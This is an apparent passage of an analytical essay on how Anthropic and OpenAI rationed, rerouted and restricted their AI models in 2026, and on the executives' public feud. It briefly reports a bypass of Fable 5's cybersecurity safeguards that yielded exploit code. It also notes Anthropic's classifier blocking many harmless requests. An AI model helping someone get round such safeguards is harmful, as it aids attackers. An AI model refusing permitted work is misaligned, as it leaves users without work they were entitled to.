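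In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing this system and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the policy in advance but left users to discover each switch themselves. The replacement was often the more capable model, so "downgrade" may be the wrong word, though many of these subscribers plainly preferred the one they had chosen.

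The word fits Codex much better. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced that automated monitors would look for suspicious cybersecurity activity on the company's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It warned that the measures might affect people doing security work, which is much vaguer than telling them that an older model might answer.

A week later, a paying Codex user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response, and posted the record from 12 February in *Ask HN* (2026), a question on the Hacker News forum. One person's log can't establish how often this happened, but OpenAI seems to have confirmed the practice. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces what appears to be a staff message saying that the company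 planned to notify users when its checks had rerouted them, so users were presumably not being notified yet. A bug had apparently flagged some people by mistake, and they were not told either.

By the standard in Altman's criticism, OpenAI was silently downgrading some Codex users four months before Fable 5 existed. It is less clear when the silent downgrading stopped. At the end of April, the software blogger Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, was still advising people who suspected a false flag to run a command that shows which model is answering. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), a machine-written summary, suggests that OpenAI had described the rerouting in its documentation by 9 July.

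Codex was still switching models five days after Altman's satire post, when Vaughan (2026) described it sending high-risk requests from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, to GPT-5.2, which was several versions older. Anthropic's fallback, Opus 4.8, was its next most capable model. Codex users also complained of mistaken flags. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed ordinary defensive work that had set off OpenAI's classifier, such as assessing a known flaw in third-party code. By then, flagged users were seeing a banner about "possible cybersecurity risk" in their conversations. Users could learn from the wording Vaughan quotes that they were under suspicion, but not that a different model might be answering.

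Anthropic's hidden measure was still worse than anything OpenAI is known to have done to Codex users, because it was harder to detect. The Codex user who became suspicious in February could find GPT-5.2's name in a log, while a researcher who became suspicious of Fable 5 on 10 June would have found only Fable 5's name.

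## Limits on who can use Claude and how much

Fallbacks affect people who already have access to Fable 5. Other limits in the summer of 2026 determined who could use a Claude model at all, and how much. Anthropic set some because it was short of computing power, some because it considered a model dangerous, and some to keep its technology away from rivals. The US government imposed the strictest limit, which made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks.

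### Why Anthropic rations Claude

Every token that a model reads or writes requires many calculations on specialised chips, which are expensive and in short supply. A bigger model generally needs more calculations per token, so the same chips can serve fewer people. Coding tools use many tokens because they read whole files and check their own work. A programmer using Claude Code can easily use more tokens in an afternoon than a casual chatbot user in a month. Anthropic also needs chips to train its next models.

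Developers pay $10 for every million tokens Fable 5 reads and $50 for every million it writes, twice the price of Opus 4.8 according to Fortune (2026). A long coding session in which Fable 5 read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost a developer $25 (2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50), before any discount for text the system had already processed. A Pro subscription to Claude costs $20 a month. The list price presumably includes some profit, so the session would cost Anthropic less than $25, but a flat fee still can't pay for unlimited use of such a model.

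Anthropic therefore gives subscribers one allowance for each five-hour period and another for each week. The five-hour limit helps spread demand through the day, while the weekly limit curbs use by people who would otherwise run Claude day and night. In March 2026, Anthropic also began encouraging subscribers to work outside busy hours. The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) compares this to a utility company asking residents to save power to prevent a neighbourhood blackout. A month later, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that surging demand was straining the company's computing capacity and that users were running into tighter limits.

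### What the stock-market filing adds

Customers had only Anthropic's word that computing power was short, and a company that wants to charge more has a reason to claim a shortage. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is better evidence, because misleading investors can have serious legal consequences. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing was the company's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48% of revenue. The filing also lists failure to secure enough computing power as a significant risk.

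These figures don't show how many spare chips Anthropic had in July. But between May and October it made a series of deals with Elon Musk's company SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, which it would be unlikely to do if it had plenty. Anthropic's other main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. The filing warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has since begun leasing data centres through outside partners to depend less on these suppliers.

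Buying enough chips for its busiest possible week would be financially risky for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company is committed to paying for computing power while its customers can leave at any time. It may pay for idle machines for years if it buys too much, but it has to ration use and annoy people if it buys too little. Forlini puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Adding the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of data centre leases to Forlini's total gives about the same figure as Mowshowitz's, so the two totals may differ only in what they include.

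### The Pro plan test

In April 2026, Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for some new customers, while existing subscribers kept it. Altman responded with a taunt. New customers in the test who wanted Claude Code would presumably have needed a Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month.

A shortage of computing power would explain the test, since coding uses so many tokens. But the test was also a good way to find out how many people would pay five times as much, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. The test did not become the general rule. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* included Pro subscribers when the company raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% on 13 May.

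Axios reported in April that Anthropic had recently started charging its large enterprise customers entirely by the number of tokens they use. This doesn't stop anyone from using Claude, but those companies have to weigh the cost of using Anthropic's best model heavily.

### Fable 5's moving end date

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said paid plans would include the model until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it. It said it would extend the period if capacity allowed, and that it aimed to restore Fable 5 as a standard feature once it had enough capacity.

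The government's order interrupted this plan after three days. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic set a new end date of 7 July and let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on the model. On 7 July, with hours to go, it postponed the end date to 12 July, as Android Authority (2026) reported, and on 12 July it postponed the date again to 19 July.

On 18 July, Willison quoted the final decision. From 20 July, the Max and Team Premium plans would permanently include Fable 5, again for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro and Team Standard subscribers would need credits to use it, and would get a one-time $100 in credits, enough for four coding sessions like the one described above.

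Pro subscribers got about 22 days of Fable 5 in their plan instead of the 14 Anthropic originally promised, but the extra time probably didn't feel generous. Willison wrote that many people had been losing sleep trying to make the most of the model before it left the plan, and he thought OpenAI was winning users simply because of the uncertainty.

Willison believes Anthropic could not keep to its original plan once it faced competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that didn't include Anthropic's best model. The timing mostly supports him. Anthropic announced two of its concessions within ten days of Sol's release, and it probably did not acquire many new chips in that time. The extension on 7 July came before the release, although Anthropic would have known that a new OpenAI model was coming. So the shortage may have been real, but Anthropic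 evidently had some choice about who was affected. Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free up chips for its customers.

### Who could get Mythos 5

Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gave an earlier Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had tools as good. By early June, the group had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

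In July, most people don't seem to have had any way to apply. Anthropic was adding partners in consultation with the US government, and said it still intended to create a programme with a more systematic application process. A small security firm outside Glasswing could apply to the free Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards for legitimate security work, but an early version of Anthropic's rules limits that programme to the Opus and Sonnet models.

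The phrase "held back" overstates what the public was missing. Anthropic said that in sessions without a fallback, which were the great majority, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 would have offered a great deal more to a security researcher but almost nothing more to a novelist or an accountant.

Another condition on both models, which got less attention, was that Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements normally had it store nothing. It said the data would help it detect attacks and that it would not train models on it. Some banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily accept such terms, so the rule may have shut them out of Fable 5 even though the model was on general release. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us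 with customers". Mowshowitz lists it among several possible reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

### Rivals and companies from certain countries

Some of Anthropic's restrictions depend on who the customer is, and one of them has applied to OpenAI. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code, but that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI's own terms ban building competing models, much like Anthropic's.

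A month later, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. Previously, a Chinese company could get around the regional ban by signing up through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China either, so the rule is less distinctive than it may seem.

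Fable 5's classifier for distillation serves a related purpose. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities into competing models. All of these rules have a reasonable security justification, and they also protect Anthropic's business. They hardly affect an ordinary subscriber, but the chief executive of a competing AI company might well think of them first when he hears "access".

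### The government's order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

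The order was based on export control, the power to keep sensitive technology from foreigners on national security grounds. This power can apply inside the country, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may legally count as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

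CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown, so Anthropic technically chose to cut off Americans too. But the order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it is difficult to see what else it could have done that evening.

Customers lost access to both models at once and without warning, though they could still use Opus 4.8 and the other models. People chatting with Claude had to choose an older model from a menu. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every tool that might call the model, including those that automatically adopt the newest version, and to check their obligations to customers before substituting another model.

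#### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic did not think the order was justified by the Amazon researchers' bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards. It complained that the letter gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a specific piece of software and fix the flaws. It argued that if such a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading AI company could release anything new.

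On 12 June, Anthropic wrote of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, it had acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass added little danger, but Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the ban lifted.

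Some Anthropic employees suspected that the administration was trying to damage the company's business. Caffier connects the ban to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. He also notes that OpenAI employees came to Anthropic's defence. This history makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted.

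#### How the order ended

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reviewed Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier before the US lifted its export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says this single filter ended an 18-day standoff. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell it about serious bypasses, and set aside computing power for its research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,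 calls the result a "fragile truce".

OpenAI faced similar pressure from the government, which had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported on 1 July in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI was luckier in the timing because the public didn't have GPT-5.6 yet, whereas Anthropic had to take a model away from people who were already using it.

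### How OpenAI's terms compared

The two companies' terms in the first half of July looked fairly similar on paper.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | Free plan, without Fable 5 | Free plan |
| Monthly subscription prices | Pro $20; Max $100 or $200 | Plus $20; Pro costs more |
| Usage limits | Five-hour and weekly limits, with up to half of the weekly limit for Fable 5 | Five-hour limit, temporarily lifted on 12 July for Plus, Business and Pro |
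| Models held back | Mythos 5, for approved organisations only | GPT-5.6, for vetted partners before its release on 9 July |

The companies differed mainly in how confident they seemed about their newest models. On 12 July, while Anthropic was postponing Fable 5's removal by another week, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was suspending the five-hour limit. He also promised to reset everyone's usage and to make GPT-5.6 Sol use less of a subscriber's allowance. Willison concluded that OpenAI didn't expect to have to restrict its model as Anthropic had.

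Sottiaux described the suspension as temporary, though, and OpenAI's paying customers had the limit until the day before Altman's satire post. OpenAI had also just launched a model and wanted people to try it. An introductory offer is weak evidence of how generous a company will be once it has customers, as the experience of Fable 5's early subscribers shows.

### How well Altman's complaint fits

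Altman's complaint best fits the way Anthropic treated Fable 5 on its cheaper plans. On 13 July, Pro subscribers could use only part of their weekly allowance on the model and expected to lose access to it in six days. The later reprieve for Max subscribers didn't help Pro subscribers, who paid $20. If Altman meant that Anthropic was reserving its best public model for people who could pay more, he was largely right.

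Altman's criticism was weaker if he meant that access was getting tighter that week. Anthropic had extended the Fable 5 offer the day before his post, and Claude Code's weekly limits were still 50% above normal. Both offers ended on 19 July, so access tightened for Pro subscribers after the post. The end of the bonus would cut a Claude Code subscriber's weekly limit by a third.

The complaint also applies to Mythos 5 and the rules on rivals, because Anthropic chose those restrictions, but that doesn't settle whether they deserve criticism. Someone who thinks an AI model can help criminals hack into hospitals will probably want a company to check who is using it, and OpenAI had its own vetting programme for cybersecurity work. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for the June shutdown, because the company opposed it and it was over by the time Altman posted.

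### What has changed since

By November 2026, security teams could apply for the newest version of Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists could apply through a separate programme for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Applicants for the security programme have to verify their identity, describe their work and vouch for their security controls. Independent researchers can join only the programme's defensive tier. By default, participants may work only on their own organisation's systems, so a consultant who tests clients' software needs separate approval.

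The price of Mythos has fallen by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic has also relaxed the data rule a little by letting some security customers keep existing agreements that it would store nothing. It is developing a system that would let businesses hold the monitored data themselves.

Ordinary subscribers have seen less change. As of December, Max subscribers can still use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models, including the new Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. These models use up the limit faster than other Claude models, so half of it covers well under half the usual number of requests. Apart from limited-time launch offers, people on the $20 Pro plan still have to pay extra for every Fable request, and people on the free plan can't use Fable at all.

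## Earlier exchanges and the commercial stakes

Altman complained about access to Claude months before Fable 5 existed. In February 2026, after Anthropic mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, he wrote that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI. By April, an OpenAI executive was telling staff that Anthropic's story was built on fear. Only one of Altman's July criticisms, the one about reliability, seems to have been new.

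### The Super Bowl advertisements

Anthropic had been making digs at OpenAI since at least May 2025, when it put up billboards in San Francisco with slogans like "The one without all the drama" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). Many people took the slogan as a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

The February campaign was much more direct. In each film, someone asks for everyday advice from a person who talks like a chatbot and suddenly starts selling something. *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man who asks a therapist how to talk to his mother and gets a pitch for a site where younger men meet older women. In another film, a short man who wants a six-pack hears about insoles that will make him an inch taller. The films end with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to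 Claude." Anthropic ran the campaign during the Super Bowl on 8 February, when a slot reportedly cost about $8 million.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that the films were not about OpenAI or any other rival. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced its advertising plans less than three weeks before the films appeared, and the six-pack film parodies an OpenAI commercial about pull-ups.

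*Claude is a space to think*, a blog post Anthropic published with the campaign, makes the same argument more soberly. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an ad-funded assistant has a reason to look for something to sell, while one without ads only has to work out what is wrong. Even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to keep people chatting for longer. Anthropic concedes that more transparent ad formats might avoid some of these problems, but it thinks advertising tends to spread once a company depends on the money. It also allows that it might have to revisit the policy, and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

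### What OpenAI had planned

OpenAI's plan was much milder than anything in the films. On 16 January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) described labelled advertisements at the bottom of answers, for American adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. Advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. OpenAI also ruled out advertisements near subjects such as health, mental health and politics, so the man in the therapist's office would probably not have been shown one.

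Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the test began on 9 February, the day after the game. OpenAI's running account of the test, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), explains that the company chose advertisements using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to advertisements. In January, OpenAI had mentioned personalisation but described the first test as based on the current conversation. Free users could turn the advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages a day. By May, OpenAI had announced plans to extend the test to eight more countries.

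So Anthropic was right that the advertising would spread, at least geographically. But the films show advertisers changing a chatbot's answers, and none of this is evidence that they were changing ChatGPT's. Most viewers can recognise an exaggeration, but someone who had never heard of OpenAI's plan could easily have concluded that chatbots were about to start promoting insoles mid-sentence.

The campaign's makers seem to have been serious about the point on answers. Their entry text for an industry prize, Clio Awards' *A Time And A Place* (2026), says that the industry's move to make money from conversations would soon shape the answers millions of people receive. OpenAI had publicly promised the opposite. It is fair to ask whether OpenAI will keep that promise when it depends more on advertising, but it had not yet shown anyone an advertisement when the films came out.

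### Altman's reply

Altman answered on 4 February, before the game, with a 420-word post that Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints in full. He said the films were funny and had made him laugh, but called them "clearly dishonest". He said OpenAI would never run advertisements in that way because its users would reject them. This claim about how OpenAI would run advertisements matched the company's stated plans.

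Most of the post was about other things. Altman wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people" and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude in total. He accused Anthropic of blocking companies it disliked from using its coding product, wanting to write the rules for what people can use AI for, and telling other companies what their business models could be. He warned that "one authoritarian company" could not prepare the world for advanced AI on its own. He didn't name the company in that sentence, but he could only have meant Anthropic.

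The accusation about blocking had a basis, because Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API the previous summer. The remark about rich people was an exaggeration, since Claude had a free plan and its cheapest subscription cost $20, the same as ChatGPT Plus, although OpenAI also offered the cheaper Go plan. The charge about business models seems wrong, because Anthropic wrote in the post that came with the films that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions" about advertising.

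"Authoritarian" is an odd word for a company whose customers can leave whenever they like. It makes more sense if Altman was thinking about a future in which whoever controls the most powerful AI might have great power over everyone else. He offered no evidence that Anthropic wanted that kind of power.

#### The reaction

Several commentators thought Altman should have kept quiet. In *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Galloway, a marketing professor, believes a market leader should never mention its competition and that Altman "just comes across as defensive". The marketing journalist Mark Ritson praised the campaign as the first effective brand strategy in AI. The games site PC Gamer mocked Altman for presenting OpenAI as democratic and Anthropic as authoritarian in a complaint about a television commercial.

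OpenAI's staff defended Altman. Daniel Steigman, who works on Codex, wrote during the game that he preferred OpenAI's "positive outlook on AI over Anthropic's negative one". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted this and called it a fundamental difference between the companies. Their comments were an early version of the complaint that Anthropic is too gloomy, and a strange response to a set of comic films about bad sales pitches.

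In June, the Cannes jury gave two of the films the Film Grand Prix and a third a gold award. shots' *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) quotes the jury's president, Pelle Sjoenell, who compared the campaign to "corporate aikido" and admired its humour and craft. The prize is a good reason to think the films were well made, but the jury was not judging whether they were fair to OpenAI.

### The April exchanges

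Early on 10 April, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. That afternoon Altman wrote on his blog that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified". He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", which PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quoted under its headline. He did not single out Anthropic in the passages that journalists quoted.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, was more pointed. He said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026). He criticised both "doomers", for their dark view of humanity, and people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours at the beach. He wanted AI companies to do more to explain how the technology would benefit families, which Anthropic's film, with its burning house and cemetery, presumably does not do in the way he meant.

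Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, objected to Altman's call for calm on the grounds that he had spent a decade describing AI in terms at least as alarming as anyone else's. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and Dario Amodei signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The objection is fair, but a man whose home has just been attacked can reasonably ask for calm, whatever he wrote in 2015.

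#### The charge of selling fear

Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, gave the clearest early version of the July criticism in a memo to staff that Platformer covered. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also said that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake by not buying enough computing power, and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that OpenAI's leaders should stop "caricaturing" Anthropic when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

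Soon after the attack, Altman himself reportedly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview with Brockman. The page for the episode, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, lists Anthropic and "the Mythos thing" among the subjects. Anthropic had just announced a Mythos model that it was keeping from the public. If Altman thought the warnings about Mythos were a sales technique, a sombre film three months later was unlikely to move him.

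#### "ok boomer"

In April, Altman also responded "ok boomer" when Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from its $20 plan. Young people use the phrase to dismiss their elders as out of touch. The test covered about 2% of new sign-ups, and Willison noted that Anthropic changed course within hours.

The taunt contains no argument, but it works as a comment on price and access because Altman made it in a month when OpenAI was changing its own prices. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that OpenAI switched Codex from charging per message to charging by tokens on 2 April, and that by the end of the month both companies appeared to be charging large businesses the full API price for their coding tools. OpenAI did keep Codex on its own $20 plan, so Altman's point was stronger for ordinary programmers than for big companies.

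### What was new in July

| Criticism of Anthropic | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts access | Altman: it blocks rivals and wants to control how people use AI | Altman: "ok boomer"; Dresser: "restriction" | Altman: it restricts its users' access |
| It misleads people | Altman: "dishonest", "doublespeak" | Dresser: it inflates its revenue | The phrase "silently downgraded" |
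| It is gloomy or sells fear | Steigman and Brockman: a negative outlook | Dresser: "fear"; Altman, reportedly: "fear-based marketing" | Altman: he took the film for satire |
| It serves the rich | Altman | At most implied by "ok boomer" | No known remark |
| Claude has become less reliable | No known remark | No known remark | Altman |

Altman complained about access every time, but the people he was concerned with changed. In February, he mainly meant people who could not get Claude because they could not afford it or because Anthropic had blocked their company. By July, he meant customers who already had it. The July complaint is more awkward for Anthropic because it is about whether customers get what they pay for.

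Altman's complaint about reliability is also aimed at paying customers. It is the least philosophical of his criticisms and probably the most useful for selling Codex. The closest remark in the earlier exchanges is Dresser's about computing power, since a company short of chips may have trouble keeping its service running, but her point was about strategy, not outages.

Altman had said similar things before July, which makes it less likely that the film or the limits on Fable 5 had given him a new opinion of Anthropic. His July remarks could still be right, and Anthropic was rationing Fable 5 that month.

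### What each company stood to gain

In February, OpenAI and Anthropic made their money in different ways. Goldman put OpenAI's valuation at roughly $500 billion and its users at more than 800 million, most of whom presumably paid nothing. Anthropic was raising money at a reported $350 billion valuation, with far fewer users but a strong business among large companies. It already earned its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so a promise never to show advertisements cost it little. OpenAI needed a way to pay for hundreds of millions of free users. Both companies presented their choice as a matter of principle, but each choice also suited the company's business.

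By April, Anthropic appeared to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Its latest reported annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, was $30 billion, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI. Dresser told staff that Anthropic's figure was inflated by $8 billion. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, including the share it pays that company. OpenAI excludes Microsoft's share from its revenue. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the terms of each partnership.

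The choice of method could decide which company was ahead. If Dresser was right, Anthropic's comparable figure was $22 billion, less than OpenAI's $25 billion. But the news site Semafor had reported that the $8 billion was instead an estimate of how much OpenAI's revenue would rise under Anthropic's method. That would give OpenAI $33 billion, also more than Anthropic's $30 billion. Platformer points out that nobody outside the companies knew whether the adjustment was the same size for both.

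Anthropic kept growing quickly after that. The computing costs in its stock-market filing imply revenue of about $11.7 billion for the second quarter, or nearly $47 billion a year at that pace.

Dresser's memo also promoted OpenAI's turn towards business customers, a market where Platformer says independent analysis showed Anthropic closing in on OpenAI's share. Coding tools are a large part of that competition, and Altman also used his February complaint to promote Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He ended the post by saying that people had downloaded the Codex app 500,000 times since its launch two days earlier, and that he believed "Codex is going to win".

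#### The race to list

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, the Romanian news site HotNews reported that each was hurrying to list before the other because they thought the first to list would influence how investors saw them (Jucan, 2026, *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*). A public remark that Claude had become less reliable could therefore reach future shareholders as well as programmers. There is no evidence that Altman made it for that reason.

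Anthropic appears to have gone public first. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share, and the Associated Press called the offering the largest on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). After the first day of trading, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, five times the valuation it had been seeking in February. Galloway had predicted that month, when OpenAI was worth $150 billion more than Anthropic, that Anthropic would be the more valuable company within a year.

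### Whether these exchanges move customers

Nobody seems to have shown that Altman's posts win customers for OpenAI or lose them for Anthropic. The February episode would be hard to learn from because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week as the argument. A programmer who switched tools that week may have done so because of a new model. Most of the Codex downloads that Altman mentioned happened before he replied to the films, so his reply cannot have caused those.

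OpenAI's advertising test offers a little indirect evidence that Anthropic's films did not turn many users against advertisements in ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI said it saw no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users were dismissing the advertisements. But OpenAI published no numbers, and it was reporting on its own product to an audience that included potential advertisers.

Galloway's opinion that Altman's long reply helped Anthropic by treating it as a serious threat is plausible, but it is based on how companies like Coke and Hertz behave. By July, businesses were already spending heavily on Anthropic's products, so Altman's joke was unlikely to make the company look more important. The little evidence from that month suggests that the products influenced users' choices more than the joke did. Willison thought OpenAI was gaining users because Anthropic kept changing its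 mind about Fable 5.

### Relations after July

Two weeks after the joke, Altman again argued that democracies must build AI before authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their power. Stan traces this argument to an article Altman wrote for the Washington Post in 2024, so it was not a reply to Anthropic's film. In February he had used "authoritarian" to describe a competitor. Anthropic shares OpenAI's concern about authoritarian governments but disagrees about how to respond, and it wants tighter controls on chip exports.

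Altman and Amodei moved much closer in September, when Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve AI models more slowly and Altman backed him the same day. Altman also said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*.

The agreement soon led four consumers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken American antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* also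 covered the case. Publicly supporting a rival's proposal is not obviously the same as making a deal with that rival, but Altman's remark gave the plaintiffs a statement to quote.

By October, Altman was again stressing the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He said he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no hacks or scams, but he would not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He also said that the two companies still differed significantly on regulation.

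### Risk, tone and control

Altman and Amodei don't seem to disagree much about whether AI could be catastrophic. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both supported a slowdown in September, though they may well disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. They differ more clearly over smaller harms. Altman says he would accept some misuse to keep AI widely available, while Anthropic blocked many harmless requests to Fable 5 to make a dangerous one less likely to get through. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI also screens cybersecurity requests.

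Their disagreement about tone is harder to define because Altman's own tone keeps changing. In 2025 he compared work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. In an April 2026 blog post he called fear of AI justified and also asked for calmer language. In July he laughed at Anthropic for sounding worried. He seems to object less to frightening statements about AI than to Anthropic using them to promote itself.

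Altman returns most consistently to the question of who should control AI. In October he said he understood why some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced systems. Proposing such rules is very different from asking for a monopoly. Altman's argument is stronger as a criticism of Anthropic's decision to reserve its best model, Mythos 5, for approved organisations than as a claim that Anthropic wants to own all of AI.

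Altman says that democratic institutions should govern AI, but Platformer lists several occasions when OpenAI opposed or tried to soften laws to regulate it, including a California safety bill and the European Union's AI Act. He often seems to use "democratic" to mean that many people can use the technology, and OpenAI earns more when they do.
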